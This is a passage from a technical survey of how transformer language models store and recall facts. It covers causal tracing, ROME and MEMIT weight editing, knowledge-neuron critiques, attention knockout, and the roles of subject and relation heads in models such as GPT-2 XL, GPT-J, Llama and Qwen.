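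The indirect effect of a vector $h$ is the probability of the right answer $o$ that its restoration brings back:

$$\text{IE}(h) = P_{\text{restored } h}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

The average indirect effect is the mean of this number over many prompts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, where the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one vector raised that probability to 0.401, the vector's indirect effect would be 0.4.

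Researchers can restore the whole residual stream at a position, or only what an attention or MLP layer adds to it. A large effect means that the restored vector carries information the model can use to recover the answer. That information may be the attribute, "Seattle", or only the subject's identity, which later layers can use to look up the city. Because tracing changes no weights, it gives only indirect evidence about what the weights store.

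### The traces in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, completed correctly. The average probability of the right answer was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run, so restoration could recover about 18.6 percentage points.

Restoring the residual stream had large effects in two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the final layers, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where the average indirect effect peaked at 8.7 points, nearly half of the total effect. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 points for restoring only the attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where restoring its outputs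 around layer 32 raised the probability of the right answer to 16.5%.

The team also tested whether a restored vector needs the MLP layers to affect the answer. They restored the residual stream at the subject's last token but froze the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values, so the restored vector could affect the answer only through paths that bypass those MLP layers. Vectors restored in the lowest layers lost most of their effect, while those restored in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention outputs instead did not produce this pattern. This is better evidence than the 6.6 points. It suggests that the vector in the lowest layers identifies the Space Needle but doesn't yet contain what the model needs to say "Seattle", and that the MLP layers between the lowest and higher layers add it.

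Individual prompts vary a good deal around these averages. The decisive token was "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric", not the last token of the name. Restoring the best stretch of MLP layers for each prompt brought the right answer back to 23.6% on average, compared with 15.0% for the best single location across all prompts, around layer 17 at the last subject token. Picking the maximum for every prompt inflates the first figure, but the gap suggests that the location differs from fact to fact.

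Meng and colleagues proposed, based on these traces, that each middle MLP layer takes in a vector encoding the subject and adds properties of that subject to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers then copies the accumulated result to the last token. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

### Writing a false fact into one layer

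Meng and colleagues tested whether the weights of these layers store facts by trying to write a new fact into one layer, using a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). If $k$ is the list of an MLP layer's match strengths and $W$ is the matrix of its value vectors, the layer's output is $Wk$. ROME treats the whole list $k$ as the key for a subject, rather than each slot as a separate memory.

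Suppose we want the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. ROME computes the average key $k_*$ at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" across several texts with different openings. It then searches for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model predict "Rome", with a penalty if the model changes its mind about what kind of thing the Eiffel Tower is. Finally it changes the matrix so that the key produces the new output:

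$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ records which directions the layer's keys commonly use, which the team estimated from 100,000 token positions in Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

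If the fraction is 0.05 for the Louvre, the layer's output for the Louvre moves by a twentieth of the change made for the Eiffel Tower. The edit therefore hardly affects the output for subjects with very different keys, but may accidentally change it for subjects with similar ones.

Meng and colleagues built a dataset called CounterFact to measure both kinds of result. Each of its 21,919 records proposes a false fact, such as that Gazi University has its headquarters in Glasgow rather than Ankara. Each record also includes two paraphrases of the prompt and up to ten prompts about similar subjects, here other organisations based in Ankara, whose answers should stay the same. An edit succeeds on a prompt if the model now gives the false attribute a higher probability than the true one. The table gives success rates for GPT-2 XL over 7,500 records, along with those for two kinds of fine-tuning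 (ordinary further training) of one layer's MLP weights.

| Method | False fact wins on the edited prompt | False fact wins on paraphrases | True fact still wins for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method that changed the model's answers to paraphrased prompts while leaving most similar subjects alone. The edited model also drew consequences from the new fact, writing that the Eiffel Tower stands across from St. Peter's Basilica. Edits generalised best at the subject's last token and around layer 18, close to where the traces had peaked. The team took this agreement between two quite different methods as confirmation that the middle MLP layers store the facts.

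They also tried editing attention by fine-tuning the query, key and value matrices of every head in layer 33, near the peak of attention's effect at the last prompt token. The edited model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome when given the original prompt, but on other prompts it still described the tower as a symbol of France. This fits the idea that attention at that depth only reads out a fact the model has already retrieved. The evidence is weak, though, because the two edits differed in method as well as location, and fine-tuning the MLP weights under a similar limit also generalised poorly, as the table shows. The experiment also didn't change attention in the early layers at the subject, which later researchers have suspected of storing facts.

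### Editing works where tracing finds little

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, and editing replaces what is stored there, then editing a layer should work best on the facts that tracing finds in that layer. Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts, but Hase and colleagues compared individual facts, using 652 from CounterFact that GPT-J completes correctly. For many of them, the trace peaked outside layers 4 to 9, which editing methods usually target in this model. Some peaked in layers 1 to 3, and others in layers 16 to 20.

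They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the false attribute, as a share of the largest possible rise:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(o_{\text{false}}) - P_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}$$

The correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of edited layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

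Tracing has little variation to explain in these figures, because ROME almost always works on the prompt it edits. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Success on paraphrases is a harder test. The choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in paraphrase scores, and adding the tracing results explained just 2.4 percentage points more. The result also held for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, where edits to other layers should fail.

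Hase and colleagues also trained the model to give the right answer a lower probability, to test whether tracing is a better guide to removing an old fact than to inserting a new one. With four editing methods, tracing added at most 0.3 points to the explained variance. It added the most, up to 3.2 points, on an artificial task designed to resemble tracing, where the edit had to make the model give the right answer even though the subject was noisy.

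Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at layer 6 can change a fact that seems to sit in layers 16 to 20 by overriding it. A large enough addition to the residual stream in one layer can outweigh additions in others. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 6 to the score of "Paris". If an edit makes layer 6 add 10 to the score of "Rome", then "Rome" scores higher, even though the later layers still add 6 to "Paris". ROME is well suited to this because it searches for whatever output vector produces the new answer. Hase and colleagues sum up their hypothesis by saying that many layers could store a fact, "and it happens that some do". They find this a little surprising, because swapping a transformer's layers usually does great damage, which suggests that it matters where information enters the residual stream.

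If the hypothesis is right, a successful ROME edit shows that a layer can supply a new association, but not that it supplied the old one. The old fact may even remain in the weights. The traces aren't wrong on this account, since Hase and colleagues think they show where a model's vectors carry factual information during a run, which is a separate question from where best to change the weights. They also credit tracing with identifying the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. They tested GPT-J and GPT-2 XL on short prompts and caution that larger models may behave differently.

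### Ten layers at once

The figure of 6.6 points for MLP layers in GPT-2 XL comes from restoring ten neighbouring layers together. Meng and colleagues did this because restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer hardly recovered the answer at all. They plotted each result at the middle of its block, so the peak "at layer 17" represents a block covering about a fifth of the model's layers. It can't show which layer in the block mattered, or whether any one of them did.

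The size of this window also affects where the peak appears. Hase and colleagues point out that a window of ten layers centred on layer 5 covers layers 1 to 10, but one centred on layer 1 is cut off at the edge of the model and covers only layers 1 to 5. That favours layer 5 over the layers before it. As they shrank the window, the peaks for many facts moved toward the first and last layers. The mismatch with editing was nearly the same with windows of five and ten, so the window alone doesn't explain it.

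MLP and attention outputs both had windows of ten layers, so the comparison between 6.6 and 1.6 is fair in that respect. But a wide window helps a component that spreads its contribution over many layers more than one that contributes in a single layer. This could explain some of the MLP layers' advantage in the traces.

If a fact builds up over several layers, it makes sense to spread an edit over them as well. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, did so with a method called MEMIT, which changes MLP layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J and gives each a roughly equal share of the work. Within a layer it adds many facts together, by changing the matrix by

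$$\Delta = R K^{\top}\,(C + K K^{\top})^{-1}$$

Here $K$ holds the keys of all the subjects, $R$ holds the differences between the outputs those keys should produce and their current outputs, and $C$ protects what the layer already stores. After 10,000 edits from CounterFact, MEMIT scored 85.8 overall, while ROME, applied 10,000 times in sequence, scored 50.3. The score combines success on edited prompts, paraphrases and similar subjects. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using several layers, because MEMIT also solves for all the facts jointly.

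### Facts the model may only have guessed

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model has memorised the fact. It might place Astrid Lindgren's birth in Sweden because it learned where she was born, or because her name looks Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly and that earlier tracing had relied on. They judged that 510 probably involve shortcuts like guessing from a name. In another check, they flagged 365 prompts whose subjects had so few Wikipedia page views that the model had probably not memorised the facts.

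They then built separate datasets for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. For shortcuts, they used invented people, about whom no model can have memorised anything. For real recall, they kept only correct answers that were stable across several wordings, concerned well-known subjects and showed no sign of a shortcut. Tracing again pointed to the middle MLP layers for real recall, but late MLP layers at the last token of the prompt were critical for shortcuts and guesses.

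This supports part of the original account, since the pattern still appears on the facts where it should. It also means that an average over CounterFact mixes processes in different parts of the model. However, the recall set is narrow. For GPT-2 XL, its 1,322 prompts cover only 191 distinct facts.

### Do the edited weights hold knowledge?

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) object to the word "knowledge". They mainly dispute the thesis of Dai and colleagues (2022) that a handful of neurons (slots of an MLP layer) store each fact. The evidence for it was that setting those neurons to zero lowers the probability of the right answer.

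Niu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar and found neurons just as easily. In BERT, one neuron in layer 9 responded to "these" and "those", and another in layer 10 to "this" and "that". Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely. But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is not plural but tends to appear with plural nouns. They take this as a sign that the neuron reflects which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

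The effects were also small. Switching off the neurons changed BERT's choice in at most 5.2% of cases on four sets of grammar tests. The paper also cites earlier tests on facts, in which editing such neurons produced the intended answer between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. So these neurons contribute to an answer, but the rest of the model usually determines it.

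Their causal traces were also less clear than the original ones. On grammatical sentences, they could not distinguish the early site at the subject from the late site at the end of the prompt. They report that many factual prompts also lack a clear division between the two sites.

Finally, Niu and colleagues tested ROME's edits on more than paraphrases. After they edited GPT-2 XL to say that the capital of Canada is Rome, it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada", and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After they edited the model to send people with a toothache to a lawyer, it still sent people with "tooth pain" to a dentist. They conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge.

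These failures are compatible with the weights holding factual information, because ROME's formula predicts them. The edit attaches a new output to the key for "toothache", and if "tooth pain" produces a different key, its output barely changes. Meng and colleagues said from the start that ROME's associations run in one direction, so changing a fact in both directions takes two edits. Unedited models also know many facts in only one direction, as Calderon and colleagues found with Oasis and the Boardwalk club. A one-way pattern that leads from "Canada" to "Ottawa" counts as stored knowledge if the term means any information about a fact in the weights, whether or not the model can use it flexibly. Someone who reserves "knowledge" for information that carries over to synonyms and reversed questions can reasonably disagree.

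### Early attention in Qwen models

Meng and colleagues had noticed that attention in the first layers mattered more in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL. They acknowledged that attention might store more of the facts in these models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) followed this up in 17 models from four families, using 100 facts that a model completed correctly.

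In most GPT and Llama models, restoring the early MLP layers at the subject's last token had the larger effect. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention had the larger effect. The team also ran a knockout test, in which they set a module's output at that token to zero in five neighbouring layers and counted how many of the model's 50 most likely next tokens were related to the subject. The results were consistent with the restoration test: blocking early attention markedly reduced this count in these two models, as it did in most of the Qwen family.

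The severing test produced a different result. The team restored a clean vector at the subject's last token while holding one module at its corrupted values, in the layers where that module's effect was most concentrated. The table shows how much of the average indirect effect disappeared.

| Model | Loss when attention is severed | Loss when MLP is severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
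| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, MLP layers matter far more in all four. Choe and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the severing test, arguing that information can bypass a severed attention layer. They trust the knockout test and conclude that Qwen models store a substantial portion of their facts in early attention.

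The same results could also mean that early attention only assembles the subject's name. Most names take several tokens, and the vector at the last one can represent the whole name only after attention has brought in the earlier tokens. Without early attention, the vector at "le", the last piece of "Space Needle", carries little information about the subject. Blocking that attention would therefore ruin the recall of facts even if MLP layers stored every one of them, and restoring it would help by giving the MLP layers the right name. This reading also explains the severing test. Once a clean vector identifies the subject, attention no longer has to assemble the name, but the MLP layers still have to look up the fact.

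On that reading, Qwen models depend more on early attention to access facts, but the experiments don't show whether attention also stores them. A direct test would have to separate assembling the subject's name from retrieving its attribute, for instance by using only single-token subjects.

Some models also don't fit the division between families. Llama 3.2 3B lost more when the team blocked early attention, which is the supposed Qwen pattern, and early attention had a strong effect in GPT-2 Large in the restoration test. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results. Choe and colleagues don't know what causes the differences, but suggest that how a model splits names into tokens may contribute.

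### Several layers for one fact, and a second way to reach it

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked which layers a model needs to apply to a subject before it can give a particular attribute. They tested Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), each on 2,000 CounterFact prompts that the model had completed correctly with a single token.

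For example, the model completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". The researchers first find the layer after which the subject needs no more processing. To do this, they copy the vectors at "Angela Merkel" from one layer into all the layers above it, and look for the lowest layer they can copy from with the model still answering "German". On average, this was about layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen.

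The second step removes layers below that point. The researchers also run the model on "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which it completes with "English". They then feed Merkel's embedding straight into a later layer, while the skipped layers hold the vectors from the Gates prompt. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need Merkel's vectors in the skipped layers. They skip as many layers as they can while keeping that answer, then repeat from the layer they reached, until the subject needs no more processing. In the paper's illustration, the embedding could skip to layer 4 but not to layer 5, and the output of layer 4 could skip to layer 8.

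The resulting paths averaged 5.91 steps in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen. These figures count the embedding as a step, so a typical fact needed about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen. A third of the paths in Llama and 78.6% of those in Qwen skipped at least one layer.

Hochman and colleagues then searched again without requiring the path to finish as early as it normally does. They found a second path that also produced the right answer for 80.1% of the prompts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These paths were longer, at 9.47 and 10.47 steps on average, and ended much deeper, around layers 14 and 18. For about a third of the prompts in each model, they could join the start of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer.

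They also tested how much the model relies on the vector at the end of a path. Once a path had finished, replacing Merkel's vectors with Gates's in all higher layers lost the right answer in over 99% of cases for the normal paths in both models, so later positions depend on what the path has built. But when they put the finished vector in the higher layers and Gates's vectors in all the lower ones, the right answer was still lost in 44.5% of cases in Llama and 56.1% in Qwen. In those cases the model must also have used vectors from partway along the path, which reached later tokens through attention before the path was complete.

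Hochman and colleagues use these results to explain why tracing doesn't predict the best layer to edit. If the model has to transform the subject several times before it reaches the attribute, an edit can succeed by changing any necessary step, whether or not the fact is stored there. This differs from the suggestion that an edit overrides the old fact with a larger addition, but both could be true, since some edits might divert the computation while others override its result. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations because the researchers changed activations and never edited any weights.

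The paper concludes that models store each fact across several layers, but the experiments don't fully support this. As Hochman and colleagues say, a layer on a path may retrieve part of the fact, prepare the subject's vector for retrieval, or convert the result into a form that later layers can read. A path of five necessary layers could therefore contain one layer that stores the fact and four that do other work. A second path doesn't prove that there is a second copy of the fact either, because two paths count as different even if they share some layers. The researchers also moved the outputs of whole layers, attention and MLP together, so the paths can't show whether attention or the MLP supplied the attribute.

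The search takes the longest possible jump each time instead of trying every combination of layers, and it looks for only two paths per fact, so there may be more. The depth of the second path also depends on what fills the skipped layers. When they held an earlier vector of Merkel's instead of vectors from the Gates prompt, the second paths ended around layer 18 in Llama and layer 21 in Qwen, although their lengths hardly changed.

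Hochman and colleagues also don't know whether a model ever uses the second path when nobody intervenes, or whether that path is just left over from training. This matters less to someone who wants to remove a fact, because if damaging the usual path pushes the model onto the second, the fact can survive an edit that seemed to target the right place.

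## Cutting attention links while a model recalls a fact

Attention knockout tests which connections between token positions a model needs to produce an answer, whereas causal tracing tests which vectors can restore one. Geva and colleagues used attention knockout in a 2023 study of factual recall. They found that MLP layers gather facts about the subject and attention heads pick out the right one, but also that many of those heads seem to store facts in their own weights.

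### How a knockout differs from removing a head

Suppose we want to know whether position $i$ takes information from an earlier position $j$ in a certain layer. An attention knockout sets the score between them to minus infinity in every head of that layer, before the softmax:

$$s_{ij} = -\infty \quad \Rightarrow \quad A_{ij} = 0$$

Position $i$ then receives nothing directly from $j$ in that layer. All other links stay open, and the model's parameters don't change.

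Cutting an attention link makes the head's remaining attention weights grow, because they must add up to 1. If a head gives 0.5 to a start-of-text marker, 0.4 to "Paris" and 0.1 to "capital", cutting the link to "Paris" raises the other two to 0.83 and 0.17. The head loses what it copied from "Paris" and also copies more from "capital", and either change could affect the answer.

Removing a whole head sets its output to zero. That deletes what the head copied from every position, but other heads can still attend to "Paris". So removing a head tests whether the model depends on that head, while a knockout tests whether it depends on a direct link between two positions.

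In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) looked for whole components of Qwen2.5-7B (layers, heads and MLP neurons) that behaved differently when the model recalled facts than when it solved linguistic puzzles. They then disabled the ones specialised for recall. Recall accuracy fell by 15% and puzzle accuracy hardly changed, while disabling an equal number of random components reduced accuracy by 2%. There were only 30 recall questions, so a 15% fall is at most four or five answers. Because the team disabled attention and MLP components together, we also can't tell from the result which of them mattered or where information moved.

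### Blocking the subject and the relation

Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts each, all of which the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", followed by "Apple". They blocked the last position, "by", from attending either to the subject's tokens or to the other tokens, which express the relation. They applied the block to a window of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in the 28-layer GPT-J, and moved the window through the model.

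Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, which would take a probability of 0.50 down to 0.20. Blocking attention to the relation lowered it by 35 to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position therefore takes in the relation first and the subject later, regardless of which comes first in the sentence.

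Most of the subject's information came from its last token, where causal tracing had also found its early peak. GPT-2 XL usually kept its answer when the link to that token was the only subject link left uncut. When the only remaining subject link was to a different token, the answer's probability typically fell by 50 to 100%.

The layer numbers are approximate because each cut covered a window of several layers. Information can cross in a neighbouring layer when one layer is blocked, and cutting the relation links in a single layer of GPT-2 XL made no clear difference. Wider windows had larger effects, as we'd expect when more of the computation is missing.

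Some of the 60% fall also has little to do with the subject. Blocking attention to the first token of the prompt caused a large fall whatever that token was. The first token normally absorbs a lot of attention, so blocking it probably forces heads to copy more from other tokens. When the team left the first token unblocked, the largest fall from blocking the subject was 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the fall from blocking the relation shrank from about 20% to under 5%. The main finding holds because the peaks stayed in the same order.

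### Three steps from subject to attribute

Geva and colleagues divide recall into three steps. In the first, MLP layers add information about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. To measure this, they applied the logit lens to that vector, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark".

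Zeroing the outputs of ten early MLP layers at that position reduced the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. (Choe and colleagues adapted this test for their work on Qwen models.) The measure counts related words, whether or not they reflect correct facts. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens included "Thailand" and "Bangkok" as well as "Indonesia" and "Jakarta".

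In the second step, attention carries the relation to the last position. The vector there can then act as a query about the subject, such as who owns it.

In the third step, attention extracts the attribute. The team counted an extraction when the top-ranked token in an attention layer's output at the last position matched the model's final answer. This happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL and 76.7% in GPT-J, compared with 31.3% and 41% for MLP layers at the same position. When extraction occurred, the attribute ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the attention layer had to raise it above many other candidates.

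Two further tests linked extraction to the earlier steps. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject reduced the share of GPT-2 XL prompts with an extraction from 68.2% to 30.2%, and blocking its attention to the relation reduced it to 31.5%. The team also gave later attention layers the subject's vectors from early in the model, before enrichment had finished, which lowered the extraction rate by up to 50%. Using early versions of the relation's vectors lowered it less.

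### Facts in the value and output matrices

This account would give a clean division if MLP layers held the facts and attention heads only moved them. Geva and colleagues checked the heads' weights and found that many appear to hold facts too. For each head, they computed how much attending to a token $t$ would raise the score of another token $a$:

$$G_{t,a} = e_a^{\top} W_O W_V\, e_t$$

Here $e_t$ and $e_a$ are the two tokens' embeddings, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's value and output matrices. The formula leaves out the query and key matrices, so it describes what a head would add if it attended fully to $t$. For each extraction, the team listed the ten highest-scoring tokens for every token in the subject's name. If the right attribute was among those ten, they counted the head as holding a mapping from subject to attribute.

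They found such a head for 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. One head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL maps "iPod" to "Apple", and one in layer 33 maps "ito", the last piece of the baseball player Barry Zito's name, to "pitcher". The mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and the most frequently used heads each held hundreds of mappings.

Chance is unlikely to explain most of this. A layer of GPT-2 XL has 25 heads, so for a three-token name the check covers at most 750 tokens out of about 50,000. An attribute picked at random would pass about 1.5% of the time, though a common one such as "London" might pass more often.

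Some of the mappings are closer to guesses than to facts about a particular subject. One head maps "Sven" to "Swedish", "Norwegian" and "Danish", and another maps the "van" in "Philippus van Limborch" to "Amsterdam". These mappings would help the model answer correctly about people it has never encountered. Saynova and colleagues found this kind of shortcut in CounterFact.

The measurement is also indirect. The formula uses the bare embedding, but a head in a running model reads a vector that earlier layers have enriched, so the formula can miss mappings that work only on enriched vectors. It also doesn't test whether removing a mapping from the weights makes the answer disappear.

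Still, the mapping from "iPod" to "Apple" is information about a fact, and it is stored in an attention head's parameters. Blocking attention to "iPod" stops the head from using that mapping but leaves it intact. Training the head's value and output matrices could erase it, but an edit confined to MLP layers would not change it.

### Partial evidence that adds up

Chughtai and colleagues found that much of the selection of an attribute happens by addition, as in their Colosseum example, whereas the three-step account suggests that a head uses the relation to select one attribute from the subject. They applied direct logit attribution to Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on 106 prompts covering ten relations.

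They call a head a subject head if the subject contributes at least ten times as much as the relation to the head's effect on the right answer, a relation head if that ratio is reversed, and a mixed head if it falls in between. They admit that these boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

A subject head adds much the same attributes whatever the question. One in layer 22 raises "basketball" and "NBA" for Michael Jordan, and it still raises "basketball" significantly when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Another, in layer 17, specialises in places and raises "USA" for Jordan, "Switzerland" for Roger Federer and "England" for Stephen Hawking. Relation heads raise a range of possible answers that depends little on the subject. The strongest one for "plays the sport of" raises "soccer" and "tennis" but also "violin", presumably because people play that too. MLP layers at the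 last position also raise many attributes that fit the relation.

The following scores are invented, but they show how the right answer can win even though some heads push for "basketball".

| Contribution after "Michael Jordan is from the country of" | "USA" | "France" | "basketball" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed heads, from the subject | 1 | 0 | 1 |
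| Mixed heads, from the relation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| MLP layers at the last token | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 4 |

If these were the only three candidates, "USA" would have a probability of about 91%. If we block the last position from attending to the subject, and ignore that the heads would redistribute their attention, "USA" and "France" tie at 4, with just under 50% each, because nothing distinguishes one country from the other. If we block the relation instead, and the MLP layers also stop contributing, "USA" scores 3 and "basketball" scores 4, so the model would answer "basketball" with a probability of about 72%. In both cases the model would fail even though every stored fact about Jordan is intact.

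Traces of this appear in real outputs. After "Tom Brady plays the sport of", Pythia's top token was "football", but "golf" came third and "quarterback" fifth. Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These figures exclude several components that suppressed the right answer.

Chughtai and colleagues also removed each group's direct contribution to the output. They left its effects on later layers in place, because later components tend to compensate when an earlier one is removed. The table shows how much this raised the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives the right answer a lower probability.

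| Relation | Subject heads removed | Relation heads removed | Mixed heads removed | MLP layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's country | +197% | +235% | +101% | +256% |
| A person's sport | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| A player's league | +170% | +97% | +186% | +105% |

Subject heads hardly matter for sports, where mixed heads probably supply most of the information about the player. How much each group of heads matters depends on the relation, though some relations in the dataset have only six or seven subjects.

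Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, reached a similar conclusion about GPT-2 XL by a different method. They trained a second model to generate texts that would give a head nearly the same output, then looked at what the texts had in common. If every text was about the Czech Republic but the relations varied, the output encoded "Czech" but not the relation. They studied 25 heads in the upper half of the model. Six almost always carried the relation and five almost always carried the subject, while the rest varied with the prompt. Heads that attended to the subject usually passed on its most prominent attribute, whether or not the question was about that attribute. For a question about who owned an audio product, one head passed on only that the product was related to audio.

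Huang and colleagues point out that Geva and colleagues measured extraction on a whole attention layer. The outputs of several heads can add up to "Apple" even if no single head selects it in response to the question. This weakens the idea that the third step involves a query but doesn't rule it out, because Huang and colleagues examined only 25 heads. Chughtai and colleagues did find a handful of heads that attend more to the subject when the relation matches what they extract, but all of those heads deal with countries.

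### What a fall in probability can show

Blocking an attention link can badly damage a prediction even if the link doesn't carry the fact. The links from the relation to the last position are an example. In prompts where the relation comes before the subject, the relation's tokens can't contain anything about the subject, because no token can draw on later ones. Yet blocking these links damaged the prediction even more in those prompts than in the others, partly because the relation's tokens included the prompt's first token. The last position needed the relation to find the fact, but the fact itself had to come from elsewhere.

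The links to the subject carry more specific information, but cutting them doesn't remove that information from the model. Blocking "by" from attending to "Beats Music" changes only the computation at "by". Every vector at "Beats Music" stays the same, including whatever the MLP layers have added. The fall in probability shows that the prediction at "by" depends on information from "Beats Music". As with a restored vector in causal tracing, that information could be the attribute or only the subject's identity, which an attention head's weights could then turn into "Apple".

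*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes an artificial model built with the answers to every relation in the subject's embedding. The first attention layer copies them to the relation's position, and later attention layers pick out the one that matches the relation. Cutting the link from the relation to the subject in the first layer would leave the model unable to recall any of the answers, even though they would all still be in the embedding. Cutting it in a later layer would have no effect, because the first layer would already have copied the answers. The construction shows that a transformer could work this way, but trained models may work differently.

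*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examines how real models handle prompts that specify when a fact applies. Predictions get worse if the subject can't attend to the time phrase in early layers, or if the last position can't attend to it in later layers. Stopping the relation from attending to the time phrase has little effect. A year in the prompt can determine which fact the model should recall without containing the answer, and here that information reaches the prediction by two routes. The paper stresses that these routes are paths for information, not separate sets of components.

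A small effect is also hard to interpret. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, Chughtai and colleagues found a head that attends only to the relation but still favours "basketball" for Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When they blocked the relation's tokens from attending to the subject, the head favoured the same set of sports for every player. Earlier heads had evidently carried the player's sport to the relation's tokens. Blocking only the last position from attending to the subject would leave that route open.

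A head can pass on information about a token it hardly attends to. In a small model that Huang and colleagues trained to add three-digit numbers, one head attended almost entirely to a single digit, an 8. The head would have attended differently if the other digit in the same column had been less than 4, so its output also showed that this digit was at least 4. A knockout that blocks only links with high attention weights could fail to block this information.

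Experimenters can check whether cutting attention links just damages the model in general. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which studies how a model matches options with their names and descriptions, also cuts other kinds of links in the same layers. If those cuts reduce performance just as much, the original drop is weak evidence that the model relies on the route in question. Even if they do less harm, the experiment identifies only a route. Finding where a fact is stored takes other evidence, such as the mappings in the heads' weights.

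### Recall heads in newer models

*Beyond Importance* (2026) supports the idea that heads carry separate pieces of information. It measures how much GPT-2 small's predictions depend on the content of one component's output by swapping in the output from another prompt. For attention layer 9, this sensitivity fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when both prompts had the same subject, but changed little when they had the same relation. The layer therefore mainly carries information about the subject, as we'd expect if it contained subject heads.

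Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, looked for the relation between two entities in three Llama 3 models and one Qwen3 model, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier on attention outputs from just before the model names the second entity. The classifier chose among five relations after training on five examples of each, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

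The classifier was right 90 to 91% of the time when it received each head's contribution separately, and 75 to 87% of the time when it received the sum of the contributions from a layer's heads. It was right about 65% of the time when it received only what the heads had copied from the last token of the first entity, so much of the information about the relation came from other tokens. The classifier's success shows that the information is there, but Popovič and Färber caution that their analysis explains the classifier's decisions and not the model's own computation.

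### How the heads' roles form in training

*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) studies OLMo-7B, an open model whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training. The team compared 40 snapshots with the finished model, using a method that traces each predicted token back to the components that contributed most to it.

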